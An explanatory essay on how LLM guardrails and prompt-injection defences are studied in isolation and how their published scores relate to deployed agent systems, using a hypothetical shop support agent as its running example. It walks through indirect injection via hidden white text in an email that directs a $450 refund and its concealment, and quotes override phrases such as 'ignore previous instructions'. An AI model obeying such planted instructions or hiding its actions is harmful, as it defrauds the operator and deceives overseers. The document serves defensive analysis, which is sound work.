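# The gap between guardrail research and deployed LLM systems

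## What is a guardrail, and where does it sit in a deployed system?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. Companies now build these models into software that searches files, reads mail, changes records and moves money, where a mistake can do more harm than a badly written answer. A guardrail is a check outside the main model's weights (the numbers set by training) that allows, blocks or changes an input, an output or a proposed action. It may be a second, smaller model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, or a few lines of ordinary code. Researchers have mostly designed and tested guardrails one at a time, but a deployed application combines a model with documents, tools, credentials, logs and people, and a guardrail's usefulness depends on all of them.

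*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's input or output and determines whether and how to act on it to reduce risk. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a different kind of control because it changes the model's weights, though some engineers call trained-in refusals "embedded" guardrails.

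### Two tools from 2023

Much of the later literature starts from Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails. Meta released Llama Guard, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in December 2023. It is fine-tuned to read a conversation and answer "safe" or "unsafe", and it follows "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). The list of categories is part of the input, so developers can replace it. Meta's own list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The model classifies users' messages and the assistant's replies as separate tasks, because users mostly make requests and assistants mostly respond to them.

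None of the six categories covers prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone plants to divert a model from its task. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* presents a separate, small classifier for such attacks, in versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters. Llama Guard 4 still checks prompts and responses, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) is a toolkit that sits between the user and the model. Developers write dialogue rules in a small language called Colang, for example to make a bot deflect every political question. The toolkit prompts an LLM to restate each user message in a short standard form, then follows the rule that matches. If no rule matches, the LLM chooses the next step. Separate checks screen the user's message and the model's reply for harm. With gpt-3.5-turbo, these two checks together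 blocked close to 99% of harmful test prompts, compared with 93% for the model without them, but they also blocked 2% of helpful prompts. Rebedea and colleagues still advised developers not to use the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

The toolkit has grown since, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* also lists checks on retrieved documents and tool calls, though input and output checks remain the most common. Descriptions in research papers are out of date. For example, *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) states that NeMo does not intercept tool calls, which NVIDIA's current documentation contradicts.

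### One request through a support agent

A hypothetical online shop gives its support staff an agent, an application in which a model chooses and calls tools over several steps. This agent reads customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. A clerk types, "Answer the latest email about order 4417 and settle whatever we owe." The request enters the deployment pipeline, the path from user input through retrieval, model and tools to the response. (The term also covers the shop's process for releasing changes to that path.) *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical path into eight stages, some of which can loop. The shop's path has seven, and the developer can give most of them a gate, which is a point where a check can stop a request, a piece of content or a tool call.

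The clerk's sentence is the user input, and an input classifier can act on it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* combines several checks at this point: a model that tests for relevance, another for safety, a moderation service for hate and violence, and plain rules such as length limits and blocked words. These checks read only the clerk's sentence, because the application has not fetched the email yet.

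In the next step, retrieval, the application fetches the email and the matching page of the shop's refund rules, and a content filter can screen both. The filter has the full text and, if the shop records it, the text's provenance, meaning where it came from and how far it may be trusted. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording the source, the author, the age and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes when anyone edits the text). But the filter runs before the model has chosen any action, so it can't take into account what action the email will lead to.

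The application then assembles the prompt by joining the shop's standing instructions, the clerk's sentence, the email, the refund rules and the tool descriptions into one long text. The code that does this can identify the source of each part and put markers around the untrusted ones, but it can't interpret any of the text. Once the parts are joined, the markers work only to the extent that the model follows them. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers imitate markers and that models tend to follow instructions placed near the end of a prompt.

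The model reads the whole prompt, so it is the first component to receive the clerk's request and the email together. The control at this stage is the model's training, which can make it less likely to obey a stranger's instructions. But the model has only the prompt to go on, so it cannot check who really wrote a line or what the clerk has authority to approve. The shop also cannot easily change that training while the application is running.

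The model first produces a tool call, which is a request for software to perform an operation. Here it requests the record of order 4417 and, on a later pass, a refund of $38. The surrounding software, not the model, moves the money, and it can refuse the request. A tool permission checks who is asking, which tool they want and with what values. It does not check the email, so it cannot determine whether the customer deserves the $38. The shop can also require approval from a person, who knows only what the approval screen displays. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* shows this for a support agent that cancels orders. The run pauses with the call pending and resumes after the person approves or rejects it.

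Each tool result goes back into the prompt. A format check can require a date field to contain a date, but a delivery note is free text that a customer may have written. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an email search whose result contains a message that the search failed and a request that the agent delete a folder "to clear the cache". A format check would accept that text in a free-text field, so a second content filter would have to catch it.

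The response is the last place to put a guardrail. An output check can remove another customer's address from the reply or compare the reply with the retrieved text, but it cannot reverse a refund the system issued two steps earlier. The comparison can also miss false replies. NeMo's 2023 fact-checking step checks whether the evidence supports the reply, so it can pass a reply that repeats a false claim from a retrieved email.

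A log can run alongside all seven stages. It can hold more than any single check reads, and by itself it stops nothing.

### Probabilistic and deterministic controls

Most of the classifiers on this path are probabilistic controls, which are checks, usually trained models, that are right only some of the time. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate requests that a guardrail stops, and the false-allow rate is the share of the requests it should stop that it lets through. Ge tested a check of this kind at the tool call, where a second LLM receives the agent's original task and the proposed call and answers "allow" or "block". Of the models Ge ran locally, the one with the best balance had a false-allow rate of 2% on malicious calls and blocked roughly 10–20% of legitimate ones. The attackers in this test did not adapt to the second LLM, so the false-allow rate would probably be higher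 against attackers who did.

A deterministic control is a fixed rule or technical boundary that gives the same decision whatever text the model generates. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, has an example that closely fits the shop. The rule lets one named user process refunds of up to $500, and it checks the name and amount in the tool call against those values. The product that enforces the rule became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It evaluates the call in a gateway outside the agent's code, so it rejects a $900 refund however persuasive an email may be.

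That is a stronger property than any classifier offers, but a narrower one. A deterministic control enforces its rule exactly as written, including any mistakes. In the AWS example, the stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 will always fail. The control also works only on traffic that passes through it. By default the gateway refuses anything that no policy allows, but AWS specifies that enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway, so a tool that the agent reaches another way is not covered.

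### A hostile instruction in the email

Direct prompt injection arrives in the user's own message. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a user who tells a support agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1000. Input checks run on that message before the refund function does, so they can stop the attack if they detect it.

Now suppose the customer behind order 4417 writes a believable complaint about a broken lamp and adds a few lines in white text on a white background. These claim that management has approved a $450 goodwill refund and tell the assistant to issue it and leave it out of the reply. The clerk will not notice the lines, but the model will read them. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the long-standing web-security project OWASP, stresses that an injection need not be visible to people as long as the model parses it.

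In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in content that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, since both reach the model as text in one prompt. It showed that invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat while the assistant was reading the page for a user. It also observed that some systems of the time did not apply their input filters to retrieved text.

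The input classifier correctly passes the request "Answer the latest email about order 4417 and settle whatever we owe". A more accurate classifier would pass it too, because the hostile lines are in the retrieved email, which the classifier doesn't receive. A filter for hate or violence would pass the email, since it is a polite note about a lamp. A classifier trained on injections might catch the white text, if the shop runs one on retrieved emails. If the text gets through, the model may or may not comply. If it does, the permission rule allows the $450 refund because the clerk is authorised and the sum is under $500. The output check then passes the reply, which is an apology. Only the log contains both the email and the refund, and someone would have to think to compare them.

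If the clerk had pasted the email into the chat box, it would have arrived as user input and the first classifier would have read it. Greshake and colleagues also list this variant, in which an attacker gets users to paste the hostile text themselves.

### The governance stack

Guardrails are a small part of what decides the fate of the $450. Someone at the shop chose the $500 limit, someone gave the clerk an account, and someone will have to notice the loss. The governance stack is the whole set of technical and organisational controls over a deployed system:

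- policy: the decisions about what the agent may do, such as the refund limit
- identity: the means of establishing which person or agent is acting
- permissions: the tools, data and sums that each identity can reach, including any isolation of the machine on which the agent runs
- guardrails: the checks on inputs, retrieved content, tool calls and outputs
- monitoring: the logs and alerts, and the people who read them
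- incident response: the authority and the procedure for stopping the agent and repairing damage
- change control: the tests and approvals that a new model, prompt or tool must pass before release
- audit: a later examination of whether the other components did their work

Authors divide the stack differently. Ge's has four layers: an isolated environment for running code, the judge for tool calls, limited credentials for agents that talk to each other, and a log that nobody can rewrite. It leaves out incident response and change control. Microsoft spreads the work over three products, with guardrails at the model, a security service that looks for misconfigurations and attacks, and a third product for auditing and data governance. Connecting separate gates is itself a design problem. In *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026)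 at the security company NeuralTrust call the existing defences fragmented and propose a single enforcement point for all of them.

### Working in a test and working in a system

A technique works in a test if it returns the right verdict on enough of the samples. To work as a control in a deployed system, it must also receive the dangerous content and return its verdict before the harm occurs, and the rest of the software must act on that verdict. Even a perfect test result doesn't show that these three conditions hold, because the tester gives the technique every sample and only records its answers.

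Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, offers scanning at four points: user input, tool calls, tool responses and output. Scanning of tool calls and tool responses is still in preview. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a team sets one violence filter on the model and another on the agent, both covering user input and output. The agent's settings replace the model's entirely and include nothing for tools, so tool calls and tool responses go unscanned. An injection detector configured the same way would never scan a delivery note returned by a tool, however accurate the detector was.

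A guardrail can also reach the correct verdict too late. OpenAI documents that input guardrails in its software kit for agents start alongside the model and its tool calls by default, because waiting for them would slow every request. A customer who types a direct injection could then receive the refund before the classifier flags the message. OpenAI recommends the slower, blocking mode where starting the main agent early would cost or risk too much. When one agent hands work to another, the kit runs input guardrails only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final answer. If the shop later splits off a separate refund agent, the input check will still run only for the agent that took the clerk's message. For such designs, OpenAI advises putting the validation next to the tool that has the side effect, which in the shop is the function that pays out.

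## Why are guardrails and injection defences usually studied one at a time?

Most research on guardrails and prompt injection tests one defence against one kind of attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reviews the standard safeguards for language models and describes each as "normally evaluated alone", though it also notes a smaller body of work on combinations. Some of the usual explanations for testing defences separately fit the papers well, but others apply to only a few of them.

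### One attacker, one boundary

A security experiment has to specify what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) considers an application that sends a model an instruction together with some data, such as a résumé to assess. The attacker can write anything in the data but can't change the instruction, and the attack succeeds if the model obeys a command hidden in the data. This setup covers the white text in the lamp email but not a clerk who tries to misuse the shop's agent, because the clerk writes the instruction, which *StruQ* treats as trusted.

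*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) makes almost the opposite choice for Uber's agents, where the attacker is a customer who can type messages but can't alter documents, tools or memory. Each choice is reasonable for its system, but the shop faces both attackers. Good results in both papers would not show how the two defences behave in the same agent.

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) defend the practice in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. They say they kept their threat model narrow because a fixed attacker and a fixed architecture make the results reproducible and comparable with earlier work. They cover direct and indirect injection in a chatbot that retrieves documents, but not attack strings optimised with access to the model's internals, poisoned training data, or multimodal attacks.

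The choice of boundary also determines what the resulting number means. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that sits in front of the model. The gateway labels each part of the prompt with its source and ranks the parts, from the system's instructions at the top to retrieved text at the bottom. It then looks for suspicious phrases, text that imitates a higher-ranking role, and forbidden commands in the lower-ranking parts. On the paper's own set of 150 requests, it intercepted all 100 attacks and none of the 50 legitimate requests.

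Alam and colleagues warn against reading this result as a complete success. They measured what the gateway let through, not what the model did next. In their comparison case, which had no defence, the pass-through rate was 100% because nothing stopped any requests. The fall from 100% to 0% therefore doesn't show how many of the attacks would have worked on the model.

Researchers who use a public benchmark also adopt its scope. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent. AgentDojo runs an agent through multi-step tasks and then inspects the state of the simulated environment. InjecAgent checks whether the agent makes the function call that the injected text asks for. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases, and the attack succeeded against an agent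 built on GPT-4 in roughly one in four.

AgentHarm concerns a different failure, in which an agent carries out a harmful task for its own user. The task contains no injection for a filter to catch. AgentHarm also tests agents individually, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, so it can't show one compromised agent misleading another.

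| Defence or benchmark | What the attacker controls | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ (Chen and colleagues) | The data in a query | Whether the model obeys an injected command; answer quality | Jailbreaks; extraction of training data |
| Prompt Control-Flow Integrity (Alam and colleagues) | The user's message and retrieved documents | Attacks that pass the gateway; false blocks; delay | The model's behaviour after the gateway; poisoned memory over several turns |
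| Layered framework (Ahmed and colleagues) | The user's message and documents submitted through ordinary channels | Attack success; false blocks; delay | Optimised attack strings; poisoned training data; multimodal attacks |
| Persona Guardrail (Pal and colleagues) | The user's message | Correct verdicts on legitimate, hostile and off-topic exchanges | Indirect injection; poisoned tools and memory; intermediate actions |
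| AgentDojo | Text that the agent reads during a task | Attack success and completion of the user's task | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads |
| InjecAgent | Text that a tool returns | Whether the agent makes the attacker's function call | Completion of the user's task; attacks over several turns |
| AgentHarm | The user's request | Whether the agent carries out harmful tasks | Attacks that spread between agents |

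The gap listed for AgentDojo applies to all five benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compared. In each of them the user's prompt specifies the task completely, so the agent never has to use what it reads to decide what to do next. None of them includes a task like the clerk's request to "settle whatever we owe", where the amount depends on the email and the order record. Wang and colleagues classify 34 of 41 published defences as unable to support such tasks. A defence that made the agent ignore everything in the email could do well on these benchmarks and be useless to the shop.

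Wang and colleagues built their own benchmark, AgentPI, to include such tasks. On it, a defence called Progent, which restricts tool use by policy, stopped nearly all attempts to switch the agent to an unauthorised tool. But it also cut the agent's score on ordinary tasks, with no attack present, to below 0.3 out of 1. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the figure may not apply to current agents. *PIArena* (2026), a platform that runs defences across several benchmarks, found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

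### Finding out which part works

Testing one defence at a time makes scientific sense. If a team adds four controls at once and attacks become rarer, it can't tell which control to keep.

*The Price of Safety* (2026) carefully tests four defences in isolation against poisoned memory, where an attacker plants false entries in the store that an agent consults later. Only the defence changes between runs, while the model, store, retrieval settings, questions and judge stay the same. The researchers then stacked all four. Because each defence wrapped around the next, a component that reorders the retrieved memories lost access to the store and failed on every question. They fixed this before the reported runs. They noticed the fault because it caused a crash, and they warn that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result. Results for each defence alone give a team some chance of spotting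 such a fault, since a stack that does far worse than any of its parts probably has a problem in how those parts are connected.

Separate tests can also show that a control works for an unexpected reason. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) probed an application in four configurations, and found 40 problems with no defences, 25 with refusals only, 6 with usage limits only and none with everything together. The authors had expected each group of defences to deal with its own categories of threat. But the usage limits, which included a cap on how many requests one internet address could make, removed all nine findings of leaked sensitive information, while refusals removed none of them. The leak took several requests to produce, and the cap stopped the sequence before it finished.

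Someone who had tested only the full stack would have seen no leaks and might have credited the refusals. The protection that actually prevented the leaks is fragile, since an attacker who spread the same requests over a longer period would probably get the data. The strongest argument for studying defences one at a time is that operators learn which defence they are relying on.

Attribution is difficult even with a single defence. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) kept the attack, prompts, defence and judge the same and changed only the text in one internal slot that the defence could read during scoring. Depending on that text, the defence had a significant benefit in three of four test conditions or in none. In a stack of several defences, each has settings like this, and these settings may affect one another.

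The number of combinations is a practical obstacle too. Ten optional defences can form 1,023 stacks, before anyone varies their order or thresholds. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) narrows the field in steps. It first picks a few effective attacks to represent each group. Within each stage of the pipeline, it then drops defences and combinations that reduce the model's usefulness too much and tests the rest against the chosen attacks. Finally, it combines the best ones across stages. This makes a joint study feasible, but it may discard a defence that looks mediocre within its own stage even though it would have caught the attacks that the others miss.

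### Retraining, closed models and production traffic

Another explanation is that many defences require access that most researchers or companies don't have. StruQ is an example. Its front end puts the instruction and the data in separate sections of a fixed template, marked with reserved tokens, which are vocabulary items that ordinary text can't produce. It also deletes anything in the data that looks like one of these markers, repeating this until none is left.

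The markers work only if the model has been trained to follow them, so Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, starting from base versions not yet trained to follow instructions. About half of the training examples were ordinary. Most of the others had a second instruction in the data section and a target answer that ignored it.

The most effective human-written attack succeeded 96% of the time on the undefended models. After the training, no human-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. An automated attack that uses the model's own gradients to search for a working string still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

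A company that uses a closed model through an API can't add reserved tokens to its vocabulary or retrain it from a base version. Alam and colleagues raise this objection to StruQ and offer their gateway as an alternative that leaves the model unchanged. The model's supplier can make these changes. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI built a related scheme, the instruction hierarchy, into GPT-4o mini, with separate levels for system messages, user messages and tool outputs. The company can benefit from such training but usually can't turn it off to measure how much protection it provides.

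Retraining explains much less of the literature as a whole. Wang and colleagues sorted the same 41 defence papers by how hard each method is to fit to an existing agent. Only 4 require a different underlying model, 7 need a large change to the agent's structure, and 8 need a change to the prompt's structure. The other 22 are plug-in components that run outside the agent's main loop. Researchers could in principle stack these 22, more than half of the total, without access to the model or anyone's permission, although the memory experiment showed that doing so takes care.

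Lack of production traffic is a more plausible general constraint. Chen and colleagues ran each attack on 208 samples from a public dataset, and Alam and colleagues wrote or assembled their 150 requests. Pal and colleagues could watch real requests to Uber's agents before letting the guardrail block any. A university group can invent attacks, but it can't easily invent the range of odd, legitimate messages that customers send, and it needs those to test what a whole stack of defences would wrongly block. Nobody appears to have counted how many academic groups have access to such traffic, so we can only judge roughly how strong this constraint is.

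The division of work inside companies is probably another reason. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that different teams are often responsible for different defences, among them model trainers, application developers, security staff and compliance officers. A team that controls only the retrieval system will naturally study retrieval filters.

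### "Rarely compose"

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also make the broadest criticism of isolated study. Their survey sorts attacks and defences into eight stages, from collecting training data to maintaining a deployed application, and they conclude that current defences "rarely compose". They argue that an injection detector, a retrieval filter, a safety classifier and a tool schema may each perform well alone and still fail against an attacker who exploits them in sequence. In their example, a malicious document influences retrieval, biases a summary, triggers a tool call and finally leads the agent to hide the evidence in its report.

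Hashemi Natanzi and Tang based this conclusion on a reading of the literature. They started from a set of known papers, followed the citations, and checked their categories against industry lists such as OWASP's. They ran no experiments and did not count how many combinations of defences researchers had tried or how many had failed. The phrase also covers two claims. Other reviewers also report the first, that researchers seldom test defences together. The second is that defences which work alone tend to fail together, and a hypothetical document can't establish that.

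Their advice on metrics is sound whichever claim is right. They want researchers to separate model-level metrics, such as the rates of successful attacks and refusals, from system-level metrics, such as unauthorised data access, time to detection and successful rollback. In the shop, model-level metrics cover whether the model obeys the white text, and system-level metrics cover whether $450 leaves the account, how soon someone notices and whether the shop can recover it.

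A deployment (S) can be described as six parts: the model (M), the code that builds its prompt (C), the data it can reach (D), its tools (T), the authority it holds (A), and the people who oversee it and respond to incidents (H). StruQ changes M and C. Its main test measures whether the model can be made to print the word "Hacked!". The test involves no tools or authority, so it can't be used to distinguish harmless failures from serious ones.

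Readers also cannot fill the gap by adding up published scores. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) audited a defence for this widely used standard, which connects models to tools. It found that researchers in this area each use their own test data and rarely state how they count a decision. One version of the audited defence had a false-positive rate of 1.51% counting only outright denials, and 11.70% counting referrals to a human as well. That version referred 68.5% of all traffic to a human.

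### Studies that test several controls together

Joint evaluations exist. Ahmed and colleagues tested a screen for user input, a ranking of the sources in the prompt, and an audit of the output, and measured what each layer contributed. The NeMo Guardrails paper reported pairing an input filter with an output monitor in 2023, so Ahmed and colleagues' claim that nobody had yet quantified the effect of such a pairing is too strong if it covers harmful requests as well as injections.

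*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) covers more of the governance stack. It measured four defences for multi-agent systems, first separately and then together: signatures on messages between agents, cleaning of text passed between them, narrow privileges, and detection of unusual behaviour. Signatures and privileges belong to identity and permissions, which most guardrail papers take as given. Its headline results are still the injection success rate and the added delay, and those of Ahmed and colleagues are similar. The headline results don't include time to detection or successful rollback.

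We don't know how common such studies are. Wang and colleagues' table of 41 defence papers lists where each defence acts, what it protects and its drawbacks, but not whether the paper tested it alongside another. Their search ended in October 2025, so it missed the 2026 joint evaluations described here. The belief that researchers usually test defences alone therefore depends on the impressions of people who have read widely in the field, and it may be less true of work from 2026 than of the papers they had in mind.

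## What does a guardrail's published score say about a deployed system?

Papers usually report a guardrail's detection rate, the share of attacks it stops, and its false-block rate, the share of legitimate requests it blocks. Both can be accurate and still mislead an operator, because they apply only to the mix of requests and the set of attacks used in the test. How much a guardrail helps also depends on the model behind it.

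### When attacks are rare

Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 requests, of which 1% are attacks. Its guardrail blocks 95% of attacks and 3% of legitimate requests. It therefore blocks 950 of the 1,000 attacks and 2,970 of the 99,000 legitimate requests, so only about 24% of the 3,920 blocked requests are attacks.

The general formula uses the detection rate *d*, the false-block rate *f* and the prevalence *p*, which is the share of all requests that are attacks:

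share of alarms that are real = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

When attacks are rare, the false-block rate matters most because it applies to nearly all traffic. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 25%, while cutting the false-block rate from 3% to 1% would double it to 49%. If only one request in 1,000 were an attack, the share would fall to 3% with no change in the guardrail.

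Ge applied the same formula to LLM judges that compare each proposed tool call with the agent's task. In the Chinese version of the test, GPT-4o-mini blocked 93.0% of 457 malicious calls and 3.2% of 464 legitimate ones. If half the calls were malicious, nearly 97% of its blocks would be correct, but if 1% were malicious, only 22.7% would be. Ge calculated the 22.7% from the test results, not from live traffic, and describes 1% as representative of typical deployments without giving a measurement to support that.

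The same judge did worse on an English machine translation of the test, blocking 12.3% of the legitimate calls. At 1% prevalence, only 7.3% of its blocks would be correct. Ge also simulated a two-step check on the Chinese test, in which GPT-4o-mini reviewed only the calls that a smaller model had blocked. The false-block rate fell to 1.9% and the share of correct blocks rose to 32.8%, but the interception rate also fell, to 91.9%.

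The choice of prevalence can make a detector look good or bad. *StepShield* (2026), which tests detectors of misbehaving agents, reports that 60% of the alarms from its best detector are real "even at realistic base rates". The base rate it uses is 8.1%, the share of misbehaving agents in its own test set. At Ge's 1%, only about 15% of the same detector's alarms would be real. *StepShield* also tested a pattern-matching detector that caught 86% of the bad cases but flagged 78% of the good ones. Even at the 8.1% base rate, only about 9% of its alarms were real, barely more than the 8.1% expected from flagging cases at random.

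A guardrail whose alarms are right 24% of the time can still be useful. In the shop's case, an alarm raises the chance that a request is an attack from one in 100 to about one in four. Only about one in 1,900 of the requests that pass is an attack. Whether that is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. If a clerk reviews every alarm, the clerk has 3,920 requests to read, most of them harmless. If the guardrail blocks every request it flags, 2,970 legitimate requests fail. Ge concludes that the judge should not be the only gatekeeper, and recommends human review or automatic rollback over silent blocking.

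The false-block rate is hard to know from a small test. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a guard against requests for data that a user has no right to see, reports no false alarms in 1,732 realistic requests, with a 95% confidence interval that extends up to 0.22%. At that upper limit, the shop would still have 218 false alarms among its 99,000 legitimate requests. Alam and colleagues' prompt gateway also blocked no legitimate requests, but they tried only 50. The same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of about 7%, or roughly 7,000 false alarms, so the shop can't judge from this test whether the gateway would block too many legitimate requests.

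### Refusals that the model would have made anyway

A harmful request to a guarded application can fail because the guardrail blocks it, or because the guardrail lets it through and the model refuses. Many papers count both as successes of the defence. *0%, 45%, or 99%*, from August 2026, counted them separately.

The researchers put WildGuard, a text-only classifier, in front of two open models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition. When WildGuard blocks a request, the software returns a fixed refusal without calling the model, so the researchers counted blocks by searching for that exact wording. Another LLM judged which of the remaining answers were refusals. The guardrail's share of refusals is the number of blocks divided by the total number of refusals, including blocks.

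The title gives this share under three conditions:

- **0%:** The attacker puts the request in an image. WildGuard receives only a harmless line of text telling the model to answer the question in the image, and it blocks nothing. Every refusal comes from the model.
- **45%:** The attacker sends the request as disguised text, for example as separate words inside a piece of Python code that the model has to complete. WildGuard reads this text and blocks 28 to 30 of the 100 requests. The models refuse another 34 to 44, so the guardrail's share is between 41% and 45%.
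- **99%:** The attacker sends the same disguised text, but the researchers show WildGuard the plain request behind it. WildGuard blocks 98 requests and the model refuses about one.

The 99% condition can easily occur in a test, but not in a deployed system, where the attacker never sends the plain request. A benchmark has to store both the plain request and the disguised version, and the test code may pass the wrong one to the guardrail. The researchers read the code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. They found places where this mistake could happen, but no published result that it had inflated.

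A guardrail's share of refusals also doesn't measure the harm it prevents, since some of the requests it blocks would have failed anyway. WildGuard accounted for 45% of the refusals on InternVL3 when it received the Python version as the attacker sent it, but the attack success rate fell only from 57% without the guardrail to 48% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When WildGuard received the plain request, the rate fell to 1%.

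A guardrail's benefit also depends heavily on the model it protects. WildGuard blocked all 100 plain harmful requests sent as text to each model. This cut successful attacks from 45 to 0 on Pixtral, which answers many such requests, but only from 5 to 0 on InternVL3, which refuses most of them by itself. A report that gave only the block rate would not show this difference.

Two guardrails that perform very differently on image requests can still give an application similar refusal rates. On InternVL3, a text-only guardrail blocked none of 100 image requests and a guardrail that also reads images blocked 99, yet the application refused 91 requests with the first and all 100 with the second. On Pixtral, the choice of guardrail made a large difference to the outcome. Attacks through images succeeded 60% of the time with no guardrail, about as often with either of two text-only guardrails, and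 2% of the time with the one that reads images.

These experiments tested two fairly small models on harmful requests, not injected instructions, so the percentages won't carry over to the shop, but the shop can use the same method. It can run its agent with the email filter off, count how often the model follows the white text, and repeat the test with the filter on. It would have to do this again after replacing the model, because the filter might become nearly redundant if the new model follows injected instructions less often, or essential if it follows them more often. The 2023 paper on NeMo Guardrails included this kind of comparison, reporting the model's own block rate beside the toolkit's.

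### Different data, different winner

A detector's rank also changes with the data. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several kinds of detector on the same 694 prompts. The simplest used weighted word counts, and another used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two language models often used for classification, and combined some detectors with hand-written rules for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

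The researchers used separate validation data to set each detector's threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm, and then kept that threshold fixed. They tested the detectors on prompts from the same sources as the training data and on three collections from elsewhere. One combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Another paired injections with harmless prompts that contain suspicious-looking words. The largest, from the company Qualifire, had 3,986 prompts, half of them injections.

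The table shows the detector with the best macro-F1, a common overall score that averages performance on attacks and on harmless prompts and has a maximum of 1. It also shows how many attacks each detector caught at a 1% false-block rate.

| Test data | Best overall score | Attacks it caught at 1% false blocks | Most attacks caught at 1% by any detector they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | RoBERTa with rules, 0.95 | 56% | DeBERTa, 74% |
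| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa, 0.75 | 34% | RoBERTa with rules, 46% |
| Injections and suspicious-looking harmless prompts | Word counts, 0.81 | 23% | DeBERTa, 35% |
| Qualifire injections | Embeddings with rules, 0.73 | 6% | RoBERTa with rules, 12% |

The type of detector with the best overall score differed from row to row, and it never caught the most attacks at 1%. An operator who chose by overall score would have picked the wrong detector for strict use every time. Akinrele and Gowda attribute the success of word counts in the third row to wording specific to those datasets, so we can probably infer little from it about injections in general.

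The figures at 1% are rough. The test set in the first row has only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 2.5%. In the third row, DeBERTa's result varied widely between three repetitions with different training samples. The figures also somewhat overstate performance, because Akinrele and Gowda used the test results to find the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, while an operator has to choose a threshold before the traffic arrives.

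The injection scanner from LLM Guard, a ready-made toolkit, shows the same pattern as the detectors trained on a few hundred prompts. Akinrele and Gowda tested it without retraining it. At a 5% false-block rate, it caught 33% of the attacks in the Qualifire set, more than the leading detectors they had trained themselves. On the set with suspicious-looking harmless prompts, it caught 0.3%. A product description could accurately cite either figure.

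Fixed thresholds can fail badly on new data. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested two variants of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, on a mixture of public datasets, and both missed more than 90% of attacks at their default settings. At a 1% false-block rate, the methods the researchers compared caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. The researchers concluded that none was fit to block requests by itself at a low false-block rate. Attacks made up 88.2% of their data, which they say partly explains why some summary scores were high.

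The harmless requests in a test matter as much as the attacks. WildGuard, which blocked every plain harmful text request in the attribution study, also blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests and 78 of 100 harmless requests that the benchmark's creators had chosen to look harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counted the trigger words in harmless prompts and found that the guardrail Granite wrongly blocked under 2% of prompts with one trigger word and almost 11% of those with three. Some other guardrails blocked none of the harmless prompts.

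Defences trained into the model have the same problem. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that a model with StruQ training refused about 70% of harmless texts containing trigger words, including documentation on how "to ignore whitespace differences" between two versions of a file. With SecAlign, another training method, the refusal rate was 3–7% for general texts of this kind but 45–65% for those about security. A company whose agent reads security reports would therefore notice the problem much sooner than a shop that sells lamps, which might never notice it.

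Which guardrail ranks best can also depend on where in the pipeline it runs. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models on users' prompts, the reasoning a model writes before answering, and final responses. PolyGuard-8B did well on prompts, missing just under 10% of unsafe ones and wrongly flagging about 9% of safe ones. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance between the two kinds of error on reasoning and responses, though on reasoning it missed 14% of unsafe text and flagged 16% of safe text.

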